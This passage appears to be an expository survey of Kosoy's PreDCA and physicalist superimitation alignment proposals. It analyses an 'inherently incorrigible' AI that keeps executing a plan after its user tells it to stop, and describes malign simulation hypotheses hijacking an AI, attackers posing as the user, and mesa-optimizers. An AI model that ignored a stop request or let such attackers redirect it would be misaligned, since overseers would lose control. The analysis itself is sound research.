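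The definition of an agent must then also specify how the agent's inner computer works. The AI must also check that the physical world contains the computations the agent supposedly runs. Otherwise it could credit Dana with thoughts that her brain doesn't carry out. Kosoy considered this check necessary but wasn't sure it was sufficient, because it doesn't show that those computations cause what the agent observes.

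Beliefs matter too, because how well a policy serves a goal depends on what the world is like. If the AI assumed Dana knew, as it does, that the pills aren't addictive, it would conclude that she must dislike their effects. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore looks for a simple combination of a utility function and a prior under which the agent's policy is a good one. It isn't clear how well this would separate beliefs from goals in practice. A false belief about addiction and a real dislike of drowsiness could be about equally simple, in which case the AI would have to rely on its model of Dana's thoughts to tell them apart.

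### Finding the user among the precursors

Kosoy first suggested that the AI serve all its human precursors. That could mean every human who lived before the AI, so she added a way to single out the user, the person causally closest to the AI.

To measure closeness, the AI calculates how much another agent's observations would reveal about the AI's action if it chose that action at random at some point. This quantity is called mutual information. Suppose the AI displays one of 1,024 codes at random, a choice that contains 10 bits of information. If Dana is looking at the screen, her observations reveal all 10 bits. If she is in the next room and hears only whether the AI made a sound, they might reveal one.

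The AI finds the overlap between everything its actions can influence from the moment it starts and everything that can influence its observations up to some later time t. As t increases, the user should be the first precursor to enter the overlap. If Dana reads the code aloud and the AI hears her three seconds after displaying it, she is in the overlap when t is three seconds. Her surgeon, who answers the AI's emails the next morning, enters it when t is about a day. Dana's grandmother, who died years ago, never enters it.

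The measurement is harder in one direction because the user can see every symbol on the screen, but the AI's sensors can't record every nerve signal in the user's brain. Kosoy suggested fixing t so short that only the user should be in the overlap, and then choosing the agent who meets the highest threshold of mutual information. She also found what she considered a more elegant definition of cause and effect, in which the AI applies the bridge transform twice. The first application shows which programs are running, and the second shows which other programs affect whether they run.

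Closeness alone wouldn't be enough to identify the user. The AI could write a program that is very easy to satisfy, connect it directly to its own outputs, and treat it as the user. Precursor detection excludes this program, since it exists only because of the AI's actions.

PreDCA also avoids the need to connect the AI to the user, because it finds the user inside a model of the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks where to draw the boundary around a person, whose outputs might be muscle movements or signals between neurons. If engineers attached sensors to the user's muscles, the AI might learn to attend to the sensors instead of the person. In PreDCA, the definition of an agent is supposed to determine where the boundary lies.

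### Only the user's past counts

PreDCA takes the user's goals as they were before the AI started, so the AI can't gain anything by changing what the user wants afterwards. There is also no reward channel to tamper with.

The AI treats Dana as a program, which determines what she would have done in any situation, so it isn't limited to the choices she made before that date. Her later actions can't change the goal, but they can still be evidence about who she was then.

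The AI never sees the past directly and has to infer it from evidence such as photographs and the furniture in someone's house. One reader asked what would happen if someone destroyed or faked that evidence. Another reader replied in the protocol's defence that events leave many physical traces, as do attempts to hide them, and that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past would probably be too weak to do much harm. The first reader asked whether the traces would be enough and whether anyone could prove a bound.

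Nobody offered one. The second part of the defence is also doubtful, because an AI might plan very well and still know little about one person's past. Kosoy's suggestion of adding the Hippocratic principle would help here.

Because PreDCA uses a single moment, the AI also won't follow Dana if she changes her mind. In Kosoy's earlier model of a changing user, the user at each moment judged the AI's next action, whereas in PreDCA the Dana of 3 May judges everything that follows. A critic feared that such an AI would permanently shape the future and build the user's biases into it, but granted that the user's goals would probably include leaving many decisions to later generations. Kosoy didn't regard lock-in as a meaningful concern. If the user wants future people to decide for themselves, an AI that serves the user will let them. But the AI has to infer that wish correctly, and the wish may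 have little visible effect on what someone does on an ordinary day.

### Combining several goals

Because a team may have built the AI, or the AI may be unsure who its user is, Kosoy's outline combines the goals of all human precursors within each hypothesis, then combines the results across hypotheses.

Utility functions have no common unit, so the AI has to rescale them before averaging them. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Dana is the user and a 40 percent chance that her sister is. It infers that an operation is worth 1 to Dana and 0 to her sister, while no operation is worth 0 to Dana and 10 to her sister. The raw averages are 0.6 for the operation and 4 for no operation, but only because the sister's scale has larger numbers. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the averages are 0.6 for the operation and 0.4 for no operation. Kosoy left the method of rescaling open.

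As an alternative, she suggested a vote, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior probability. Majority preferences can form a cycle, as in this example with three policies.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A, B, C |
| 2 | 35% | B, C, A |
| 3 | 25% | C, A, B |

A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The voting rule Kosoy proposed, called maximal lotteries, picks an option at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities can beat on average. Here it picks A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent.

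*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds a round of bargaining between the possible users. The policy with the highest average utility becomes the fallback, and the AI looks for a change that all of them would welcome by their own beliefs. People with different beliefs can all expect to gain from the same change, even if the average by the AI's beliefs can't rise. Suppose that, by their own beliefs, the fallback is worth 0.6 to Dana and 0.4 to her sister, policy X is worth 0.9 and 0.5, and policy Y is worth 0.75 and 0.65. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory, picks the policy with the largest product of gains. X and Y have the same total gain, but Y divides it more evenly, so its product is larger (0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, compared with 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for X) and the AI chooses Y.

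### Why "find this agent" might be simple

In 2022, Kosoy defended this indirect approach against the view that human values are too complicated to teach an AI correctly on the first try. She agreed that they are a complex accident of evolution, but argued that much of what the AI has to learn is contained in the instruction "find this other agent, and what their values are", which she thinks is simple. In her view, agents and values are natural concepts because they belong to the general explanation of why thinking machines work at all. A short definition could then point to a particular person's values, however complicated those are.

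A reader replied that it is much harder to get a natural concept into an AI's goals than into its beliefs. Kosoy agreed that naturalness alone doesn't achieve this. She plans to find a precise mathematical definition of the concept and build it into the AI's design, rather than hope the AI learns the right concept in training.

The reader also doubted that people are coherent enough to have goals such a definition could find. Kosoy thinks much apparent irrationality is rational behaviour that deceives others, and often the person too. She argued that where people really are incoherent, their preferences are only roughly defined, so the AI only needs to infer them roughly. The reader wasn't convinced, because a person might have several conflicting parts whose values would have to be reconciled, or might have views about how their own preferences should change. The result could be very complicated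 to work out and leave no more room for error than a coherent goal would.

Kosoy suspected that rational parts that bargain end up acting like one agent with a single goal. That would give the AI something definite to look for, but wouldn't make it easier to find. Her argument about rough preferences works best when several interpretations of a person are equally good, and is weaker when the person would reject most of them after thinking about them.

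Kosoy wasn't sure that the method would work for cats. The AI has to pursue an agent's goals better than the agent can, and it may be unclear what "better" means when those goals are only roughly defined. For a human, the AI could act like the same person with a more powerful inner computer, but Kosoy guessed that cats have no such inner computer.

### An AI that stops deferring

A DIRL agent hands over decisions when it is unsure, and an HTDL agent depends on the user's latest report. But once a PreDCA agent is confident that it has identified its user and the user's goals, it defers to the user only as far as those goals require. Kosoy called this "inherent incorrigibility" and listed it among the protocol's main weaknesses.

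Suppose Dana tells the AI to stop in the middle of a plan. Finishing the plan is worth 10 if the AI has her goals right and −1,000 if it has them wrong. Stopping is worth 0. If p is the probability that the AI has her goals wrong, it carries on as long as 10(1 − p) is greater than 1,000p, or p is below about 1 percent. Her protest is evidence of a mistake, but if it raises p only from 0.01 to 0.5 percent, the AI still carries on. It would stop if she had valued being able to stop machines more than the plan's benefit.

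This calculation covers only the mistakes that the AI can consider. If the formula for g were flawed, the AI would still use it to work out what Dana wants, and p would not include the chance that the formula is wrong. If Dana protested, the AI would treat her protest as more data for the same formula. The earlier protocols also depend on their definitions, but they give the user more ways to interfere when something goes wrong.

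In partial defence, Kosoy says she thinks corrigibility is so underspecified that a full solution to alignment might show it to be the wrong thing to ask for. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she writes that it is not an especially natural concept, which makes it hard to formalize and build, though she considers weak versions such as the Hippocratic principle feasible. She also hoped that powerful interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside an AI, would reduce the danger. Before letting an AI act, people might use these tools to check whom it has identified as its user and what goals it has inferred.

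That check would be valuable because, if a malign hypothesis led the AI to mistake an attacker running a simulation for its user, the AI would pursue the attacker's goals instead.

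## PreDCA: ruling out simulation hypotheses

Evidence alone may not rule out a hypothesis in which someone is simulating the AI, but the AI can check which precursors the hypothesis contains. The simulators are precursors of the AI, just as Dana is in the ordinary world, because the AI's code would not be running if they had chosen not to run the simulation. PreDCA's second step, classification, uses their presence to discard such hypotheses before they can influence the AI's actions.

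In the interview with Filan, Kosoy described how an attack might unfold if nothing stops it. In the simulated world, something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program that the simulators chose, and something terrible happens if it doesn't. The AI makes the switch, and the hypothesis is refuted when the wonderful thing doesn't happen, but by then the new program is in charge. Threats are even harder to refute, because an AI that always obeys never learns what would have happened if it had disobeyed. An AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, since the simulators can choose a forecast that leads people to do irreversible harm.

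### From detection to removal

Suppose Dana's AI is considering two hypotheses. In the ordinary hypothesis, it runs on a computer in her house. In the simulation hypothesis, a civilization in a universe with simpler laws is simulating the house and everything in it. The simulation hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, so a Bayesian AI would be 99.9 percent sure of it.

1. Detection. The AI looks for agents in the simulation hypothesis and asks which of them could have prevented it from existing. Dana could have left it switched off. Her cat could have knocked the computer off the table. The engineer in charge of the simulation could have cancelled it.
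2. Classification. The AI labels each precursor benign, malign or irrelevant. Dana is human and therefore benign. The cat is irrelevant. The engineer is not a human, an animal or an AI that people built earlier, so the AI labels the engineer malign.
3. Removal. One malign precursor is enough, and the AI discards the whole hypothesis.

Under the ordinary hypothesis, the precursors include Dana, the cat and perhaps an older AI, also irrelevant, that wrote some of the code. None is malign, so the AI keeps this hypothesis and then infers Dana's goals. It rejects the simulation hypothesis despite that hypothesis's greater weight. It can do this on its first day without asking anyone, whereas an AI that asks its advisor when hypotheses disagree has to wait for a disagreement.

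An AI might come to believe it is in a simulation even if it isn't, because its prior favours short descriptions. One reader made this point in reply to another, who thought that every safety proposal has to assume that nobody is living in an adversary's simulation. Before designers can tell the AI that simulation hypotheses are false, they have to define which worlds count as simulations. PreDCA roughly defines them as worlds in which the wrong kind of agent could have prevented the AI from existing.

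### Building the classifier

Kosoy suggested telling precursors apart partly by g, which measures how well an agent pursues its goal compared with random behaviour. She also suggested using the agent's computing power, which could reveal a being able to simulate a house and the brains of the people in it. The designers might add a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, along with what they know about other AIs. But she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because it requires knowledge from outside computer science, and she listed this among her main concerns about PreDCA.

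A critic doubted that a model of human thinking would help much, because it would have to be very precise to exclude attackers who can closely resemble humans. The model could also describe only how humans compute, so to check whether a precursor has a human body, the AI would need to recognize physical things like cells in whatever terms its hypotheses use, which is itself a hard problem. And if the simulators really were humans in another universe, the classifier would label them benign.

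Kosoy's outline requires the classifier to catch most malign simulation hypotheses, measured by probability, but that may not be enough. If the malign hypotheses together have 1,024 times the weight of the ordinary one and the classifier catches 99 percent of that weight, the rest is still about ten times the weight of the ordinary hypothesis. To bring the malign share below 1 percent, the classifier could miss only about one part in 100,000 of the malign weight. Kosoy told Filan that a simulation hypothesis might be 100 bits shorter than the ordinary one, which would make the ratio about 10^30. The accuracy the classifier needs therefore depends on the same ratio that determined how many questions an imitator has to ask. Physicalism should reduce the ratio, because much of the simulators' advantage comes from the bits an ordinary hypothesis needs to locate the AI's sensors.

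The classifier can also mistake a harmless precursor for a malign one. A company can behave like an agent with its own goals and could have prevented the AI from existing, so it may count as a precursor. If the classifier labelled it malign, the AI would discard the true hypothesis and might serve a user who doesn't exist. To reduce this risk, Kosoy's rule discards a hypothesis only if some precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Requiring more certainty makes the AI less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but more likely to keep a simulation hypothesis whose attacker is hard to classify.

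### Attackers who pose as the user

PreDCA identifies the user as the precursor causally closest to the AI. Simulators can also be very close causally, because they can pause the simulation, read what the AI has just displayed and change its next input before a simulated millisecond has passed. Kosoy warned that a simulation might be arranged to make a malign agent look like the user, so user detection probably couldn't replace the classifier.

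She later proposed a simpler filter and no longer thought the model of human thinking was necessary. Every agent whose causal loop with the AI is shorter than some threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the same rule. Suppose the threshold is ten seconds. Dana typically responds to the AI within three seconds, and the simulators respond within a millisecond, so the simulation hypothesis has at least two users and the AI discards it.

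A reader asked whether the simulators could push Dana over the threshold by slowing her down. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to match what the AI would see in the ordinary world, including its exchanges with Dana, or the AI's observations will refute it. The simulators might still add small delays that the AI can't detect, but responding in 3.1 seconds instead of 3 would leave Dana well under the threshold.

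Kosoy was more concerned about crude simulations. The simulators might run a puppet that produces the words and movements the AI expects from Dana without the thinking behind them. If the puppet doesn't count as an agent, the simulators are the only user left, and the hypothesis passes the test. The rule could be changed so that crude copies of people count as possible users. Or it may turn out that any copy good enough to fool the AI is already an agent with roughly Dana's goals, in which case the rule needs no change. Kosoy thought settling this would probably take more mathematics.

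Counting users also seems to miss simulators who always wait until the next simulated day to react to the AI. They stay outside the threshold, so Dana is the only user. The AI then infers her goals correctly, but the simulators still control its predictions. It might replace itself with their program, believing this is best for her. To exclude this case, Kosoy needs an argument about the AI's beliefs as well as its choice of user.

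### Other unwanted optimizers

Unintended goals could come from training as well as from simulators, because training can produce a mesa-optimizer, a part of the AI that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Preventing this is the problem of inner alignment, and Kosoy argued that PreDCA's filter might solve it too.

Her argument concerns model-based AI, which learns models of the world and then uses them to work out a policy. She suspects that the second step can't create a mesa-optimizer, because it involves control but no learning. Any mesa-optimizer would then have to come from a model, which in PreDCA means a hypothesis. She also argues that any plausible physicalist hypothesis containing a mesa-optimizer must look like a malign simulation hypothesis, which the AI would discard.

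Kosoy added that modern deep reinforcement learning may not separate learning from control so clearly. An AI might plan within a hypothesis by training a value function, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. She would treat that network as part of the hypothesis, which keeps the argument consistent. But it isn't clear how the AI would search the network for precursors, since a value function only has to output numbers and may not describe a universe.

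Another reader saw a danger in the procedure that updates the hypotheses. A brute-force search through all of them is too simple to hide an agent, but a practical AI would need shortcuts. A mesa-optimizer could develop inside those shortcuts without appearing in any hypothesis, so the filter would never examine it. The mesa-optimizer could favour hypotheses that are slightly wrong about Dana in a way that suits its own goal, for example by exaggerating how much she wants the AI to acquire more computers.

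Kosoy said the AI would use an algorithm proven, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than an open-ended collection of shortcuts. She pointed to existing proofs for support vector machines, a standard method for sorting data into classes, and for reinforcement learning in small Markov decision processes. If such a theorem covered the AI's algorithm, a mesa-optimizer could not reliably steer it towards false hypotheses. The reader said this resolved the main misunderstanding behind the worry.

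In another discussion, a reader objected that PreDCA then assumes a solution to the central problem of inner alignment and handles only a special case that its own design creates. That currently seems a fair description. Nobody has an efficient algorithm with such a guarantee for hypotheses rich enough to describe people and the machines they use, and the proofs for small decision processes assume realizability. Kosoy believes deep learning has theoretical guarantees that nobody has discovered yet. Researchers would have to find and adapt them or invent a different algorithm, which she thinks is easier when they know exactly which property they need.

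A usual convergence theorem would also fail to rule out the simulation attack, because the AI might converge on the truth only after the attack. The theorem therefore has to cover the filter, or its replacement, as well as the learning algorithm.

### Attacks on the computer

Encryption and using quantilization to choose which programs to run were the only defences Kosoy knew for other protocols against malign hypotheses that do harm through the hardware they run on. PreDCA might not need a separate defence. She assumes that the AI's core is too weak to mount such an attack, so the attack requires the AI to run some program on an external computer. The AI would discard the malign hypothesis that recommends this program before acting on it. But the core must first find the attackers in the hypothesis without running them in enough detail to cause harm.

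The AI also needs reasonable beliefs about the programs it does run. Suppose a program would add 0.001 to the value of Dana's future, while a program that took over the computer would reduce that value by 1. The AI should run the program only if it thinks the chance of a takeover is below 0.1 percent. If its prior puts the chance at 1 percent for every program, it may never run any and never learn that most are harmless. If its prior rules out dangerous programs entirely, it will eventually run one. Kosoy hoped to find a prior between these extremes, and expected this to become easier the more engineers hardened the system.

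### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy thought that PreDCA might be immune to malign hypotheses even without an explicit filter. She based this on a conjecture modelled on Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, which Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues (2023) revisit in *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*. Aumann proved that two Bayesians with the same prior can't give an event different probabilities if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

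For example, suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and Dana and her sister consider both equally likely. Dana sees one flip land heads and puts the chance that the coin favours heads at two thirds. Her sister sees another flip land tails and puts it at one third. Once they share their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both arrive at one half.

An ordinary AI and its user can disagree indefinitely, even if they use the same formula for their priors and see the same events. Each prior is over its owner's observations, so the same formula gives two different priors. If the simulators write the data from the AI's camera where a short program can find it, the AI has a reason to favour the simulation hypothesis. They have not done this for what the user sees, so she has no such reason. Kosoy described the simulation attack to Filan as this kind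 of failure of Aumann agreement.

She conjectured that two physicalist agents would come to hold compatible beliefs if

- they live in the same physical universe,
- each can see what the other sees,
- neither has a privileged place in the universe,
- they start from similar priors, and
- possibly, they have similar goals.

Physicalist hypotheses need no bits to locate the observer, so the simulators gain nothing by putting the camera's data in a convenient place. If the AI watches Dana closely, a simulation that fools it indefinitely has to include a detailed simulation of Dana. A physicalist Dana would regard every place where her program runs as somewhere she might be, so she would consider the simulation about as plausible as the AI does.

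If the conjecture is true, the AI will settle on hypotheses that all contain Dana as its user, and its beliefs will differ from hers only where it reasons better. The patient simulators could persuade the AI to replace itself only by telling it a story that Dana should believe too. The AI wouldn't need a classifier, because it would serve the right person under any surviving hypothesis.

The AI and Dana could agree and still be wrong, since both could assign a high probability to the same false simulation hypothesis. Dana should believe, in this sense, whatever she would conclude if she reasoned as well as the AI. The real Dana may never have thought about simulators and might be horrified by what the AI does because of them. If true, the conjecture would mean that the AI acts sensibly given her starting point, which is what a subjective regret bound requires.

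### Shared goals and similar priors

The condition about goals could make the argument circular. The AI gets its goals from whoever it believes is the user. If agreement requires the AI and Dana to have similar goals, the theorem applies only if the AI has already identified her and inferred her goals correctly, which is what Kosoy wanted the theorem to guarantee. The condition may be hard to avoid, because an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, and which case is worst depends on the agent's goals.

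Kosoy acknowledged that this might make the whole argument "a useless tautology". She also saw a possible way out, based on a vague analogy with programs called FairBots. These play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots play each other, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Kosoy did not work out how a similar argument would apply to the AI and its user.

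In 2023 she restated the idea in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* as the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which no longer mentions goals. The conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will converge to similar posteriors (their beliefs after accounting for the evidence). It isn't yet mathematically precise, because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no real rule for updating beliefs and therefore no well-defined posterior in general. Kosoy meant that the agents would behave as if their beliefs were similar.

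Kosoy also left open whether people are physicalist agents at all. If Dana's beliefs are organized around her own point of view, the conjecture doesn't apply to her. It is also uncertain how similar the AI's prior would be to Dana's. In a world without traps, a moderate difference doesn't matter because both can learn the truth. But at the two-button panel, the first press is final, and they see no evidence before it that could bring their estimates closer. If Dana gives world X a 90 percent chance and the AI gives it 10 percent, the AI presses the button she expects to be fatal. Kosoy thought the difference might not be critical in practice, and suggested that the protocol could rely more on the prior it infers for the user.

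Nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. In a later review of progress on the agenda, Kosoy listed work on quantum mechanics, infra-Bayesian learning and bargaining between agents, but nothing on agreement. Kosoy's papers and lectures since then are mainly about online learning, regret bounds and statistical learning theory.

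## Physicalist superimitation and computational superimitation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the 2023 overview that contains the agreement conjecture, renames PreDCA "physicalist superimitation" and specifies it more briefly. Kosoy prioritizes the general theory of agents, but she presents the protocol as a fairly concrete example of how that theory could solve alignment.

### The same goals, pursued better

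A superimitator receives the policy of another agent, the original, and pursues the original's goals much better than the original does. Inverse reinforcement learning usually aims only to match the original's performance, or to improve on it by being less noisy.

An AI can infer a person's goals most easily when it has the least room to improve on what she does. If Dana plays chess perfectly, her moves show that she wants to win, but no AI can play better. If she plays badly, an AI could play much better, but her moves may also fit other aims, such as keeping her queen for as long as possible. An AI that skillfully pursued the wrong aim could leave her worse off than playing alone.

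The superimitator therefore needs some advantage over the original. Kosoy considers giving it extra actions and sensors, but an AI that has the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves hasn't made anyone happy. She also considers letting it act alongside the user, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but it might then become an "experience machine" that only feeds the user pleasant observations.

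Kosoy prefers to give the AI more computing power. Suppose Dana has ten errands and wants the shortest round trip. There are 1,814,400 possible routes, and she works out the lengths of 20 in her head. If her thoughts count as part of her policy, her calculations reveal what she is trying to minimize, even though the route she picks is mediocre. An AI with a faster computer can compare all the routes. Kosoy expects the mathematical analysis to use a limit in which both agents can run every program, but the AI approaches that limit faster.

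### What remained of PreDCA

The 2023 protocol has five steps. The AI carries out the first four for each hypothesis in its prior.

1. It finds all the agents.
2. It picks out the user.
3. It discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
4. It infers the user's utility function and, in a fuller version, the user's prior.
5. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's own user. In the fuller version, the possible users then bargain over improvements.

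Several parts of PreDCA remain, but Kosoy replaced or dropped others.

| PreDCA | Physicalist superimitation |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses describe the world from outside | Kept |
| A score measures how well an agent pursues a simple goal | Kept, with the agent's prior inferred too |
| Only the user's values from before the AI's influence count | Kept |
| The AI searches for its precursors | Dropped as a separate step |
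| A classifier labels precursors benign, malign or irrelevant | Replaced by the rule that there must be exactly one user |
| The AI combines the goals of all human precursors | Replaced by one user per hypothesis |

The room where the AI starts is part of the protocol. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up with the user in front of it, so that the two have a shorter causal loop with each other than either has with anyone else. She warns that designers must set the threshold for agency correctly and keep other agents out of the room, or risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film about a scientist whose experiment merges him with an insect. If a fly in Dana's room counted as an agent, the AI might identify two users and discard the true hypothesis.

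### Traps without an advisor

As in PreDCA, delegation has no role. Kosoy considers it an advantage that the AI can pursue the user's goals directly, without limits on its methods or impact and without people needing to understand its plans.

Traps remain, and the AI has to avoid them using its initial beliefs. Kosoy later sketched a definition of learning for physicalist agents that allows for this. Because of traps, no agent can in general learn the truth about the physical world, so under this definition the agent learns about mathematics instead. In a training phase, a learner runs programs on a simulator, for example to see how possible plans would turn out, and writes its own program. It can't observe the outside world while doing this. In the deployment phase, a controller runs that program and acts. With enough computing power, the agent should plan nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian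 with the same prior about the physical world.

At the two-button panel, such an agent can think indefinitely and still press the fatal button. If its prior gives worlds X and Y equal probability, the best achievable expected utility is about one half, so the agent meets the standard. A superimitator has no advisor to supply the missing information, so it needs a prior that already contains that information, or it has to rely on the prior it infers for the user. Kosoy warns that shaping the prior to deal with traps might make the AI less capable, and that some of this loss of capability may be unavoidable.

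### An agent that can't want something to stop

The original version of infra-Bayesian physicalism had a more basic flaw. A physicalist agent's values concern which programs run, and people count as programs. The agent could want a program to run but could not effectively want one not to run.

Suppose a computer is running a detailed simulation of a person in pain, and Dana would want it stopped. The loss is 10 if the simulation runs, and switching the computer off adds 1. The AI should switch it off, which would reduce the loss from 10 to 1. But with the original bridge transform, the AI can never rule out that a program is running, so even with the computer off it has to allow for the simulation still running somewhere. The AI plans for the worst case, which is a loss of 11 if it switches the computer off and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the computer on.

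There is no such problem if Dana wants a program to run, because the AI can rule out the worst case, in which it isn't running, by running it. This restriction, the monotonicity principle, means that an additional running program can never make things worse by the agent's values. One odd consequence is that a selfish agent with several copies could care only about the best-off copy.

A year after publishing *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. She said every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". In 2023 she considered keeping the principle for the AI and accepting that the AI would ignore some of the user's wishes. She suggested the difference might be small because the AI would have little reason to run the programs the user objects to. That may be true of suffering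 the AI itself would cause, but the argument doesn't cover suffering that already exists or that someone else causes.

Another option was a "transcartesian" agent, which gives the user, rather than itself, a special place in the universe. Its values depend on the user's actions and observations, so the monotonicity principle doesn't apply. The agent might believe in a simulation hypothesis that looks simple only from the user's point of view. Kosoy doesn't regard this as a failure of alignment, because the user should find the same hypothesis convincing.

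### The conservative bridge transform

Kosoy then found a way to remove the principle, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents the method with proofs. Larger sets of physically indistinguishable output lists tend to mean that fewer programs are running, because a running program must have the same output in every list in the set. The original transform, now called liberal, accepts every set that doesn't contradict the hypothesis, including sets with a single list, in which every program is running. The new, conservative transform starts from the largest sets the hypothesis allows and adds only what consistency requires. In effect, it treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis gives a reason it must be.

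For example, someone who arranges 63 chairs in 7 full rows of 9 has in effect computed 7 × 9, because the arrangement depends on the product. Under the conservative transform, nobody counts as computing 7 × 9 if nothing anywhere depends on the product. Similarly, the simulation can count as stopped when the AI switches off the basement computer. This lowers the loss to 1, so the AI switches the computer off.

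Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a consistent hypothesis about which programs are running. Under a consistent hypothesis, a program's result is uncertain unless the program is running somewhere. The transform can also produce every consistent hypothesis, including those in which particular programs don't run.

The repair loses a convenient property of the liberal transform, under which making a hypothesis more specific never adds possibilities to the result. Suppose the world has only one possible physical state and a program returns either 1 or 2. If the hypothesis allows both answers, the result of the conservative transform is that the program isn't running. If the hypothesis allows only 1, the result is that the program is running, a possibility the vaguer hypothesis excluded. This might be a problem for PreDCA's precursor test, which relies on replacing hypotheses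 with vaguer ones.

Kosoy thinks the old principle is still partly true of learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident from observation that it isn't. The AI can now want the simulation to stop, but it has to rely partly on its prior to believe that the simulation has stopped.

If an AI predicts someone's pain in enough detail, the prediction may itself be a program that suffers, a danger known as mindcrime. A physicalist AI that counts suffering as bad would avoid such predictions and rely on rougher ones. Ogren notes that this caution could interfere with learning, and that designers might have to exempt programs on a single trusted computer. The exemption would make learning easier, but the AI would then ignore some of the harm it causes.

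### From physicalist to computational

Computational superimitation (COSI) is another name for physicalist superimitation. Kosoy renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism "formal computational realism" to fit the vocabulary of academic philosophy, and renamed the protocol to match. She says the theory can even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless combined with beliefs about computable mathematics.

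No separate specification of COSI seems to be available, so the 2023 steps are the best guide to its assumptions. The user must have goals definite enough for the AI to infer, and must be the only agent in a very short causal loop with the AI when the AI starts. The AI's beliefs must also be close enough to the user's for it to avoid traps the user would have avoided. Some practical algorithm must approximate the whole calculation. The repair removes the earlier requirement that human values obey the monotonicity principle.

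### Two theorems from 2025

The final step, choosing a policy, has the most mathematics behind it. Appel and Kosoy study when an agent can learn to act well if each hypothesis allows a set of outcomes for every action. The answer depends on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which is roughly how much reward per round the agent might lose under hypotheses it can't yet distinguish from its current beliefs. A number ε sets how close a hypothesis must be to those beliefs to count as indistinguishable.

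If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can make good enough estimates, the agent's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1, so its average regret per round goes to zero. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

The estimates come from an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that bets against the market's forecast when they disagree, and the algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. If the forecast kept contradicting a true hypothesis, that hypothesis would keep profiting until it owned more than the total wealth. This is impossible, so the forecast can't stay wrong for long.

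A forecast can also be too high and still be consistent with the true hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a lever's average reward is at least 0.7. The lever always gives 0.8, but the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast fits the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis can't profit from the error. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the market's forecast is too high.

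For a task with H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, their bound on total regret is

H · √(S³ · A · T)

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 20 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, this falls below the largest possible regret only after 2 million episodes. The agent also knows its reward function and starts afresh in each episode. A superimitator has to infer what is valuable and gets no fresh start.

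The other theorem concerns prediction alone. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion without assuming anything about the driver. The laws of physics limit how far the car can move in the next second, but the driver decides what happens within those limits. The learner predicts a set of outcomes, and the prediction is correct if the set contains what actually happens and nothing the true hypothesis forbids.

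Kosoy proves that every class of such hypotheses falls into one of three groups, according to how many mistakes the best possible learner makes over N predictions: at most a fixed number, about √N, or a number proportional to N. In the second group, the learner makes about 1,000 mistakes over a million predictions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Learning sets of allowed answers can be much harder than learning single answers. Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions. Drivers may turn either way at all but one, where they may only turn right, and the learner doesn't know which one that is. If it predicts "left or right" at that junction, it can't detect its mistake, because a right turn is consistent with both "left or right" and "right only". To be safe, it has to predict "right only" at every junction until it sees someone turn left there, which can lead to 999 mistakes. In ordinary online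 learning, where each hypothesis gives a single answer, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses needs to make at most 9 mistakes.

This theorem is relevant to how the AI learns its hypotheses, since any description of the world it could use has to leave a lot unspecified. Kosoy developed it while looking for a language that builds hypotheses from parts and lets an algorithm learn them efficiently. But the theorem still assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, and the learner takes no actions, so it can't fall into a trap.

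Most of the steps that make COSI an alignment protocol have no such support.

| Step | Mathematical support |
|---|---|
| Tell which programs are running | Proven properties of both bridge transforms |
| Find the agents | A few simple properties of the score, such as a limit set by the length of the agent's program |
| Identify the user | No published theorem |
| Exclude simulation hypotheses | The agreement conjecture, not yet precise |
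| Infer the user's goals | A conjecture that was false as first stated |
| Choose a policy | Regret bounds for other infra-Bayesian agents, but none for physicalist ones |

Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents the biggest hole in the framework now that the monotonicity problem is solved. Researchers still have to define regret for these agents before they can prove a bound on it.

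### The 2026 exchange

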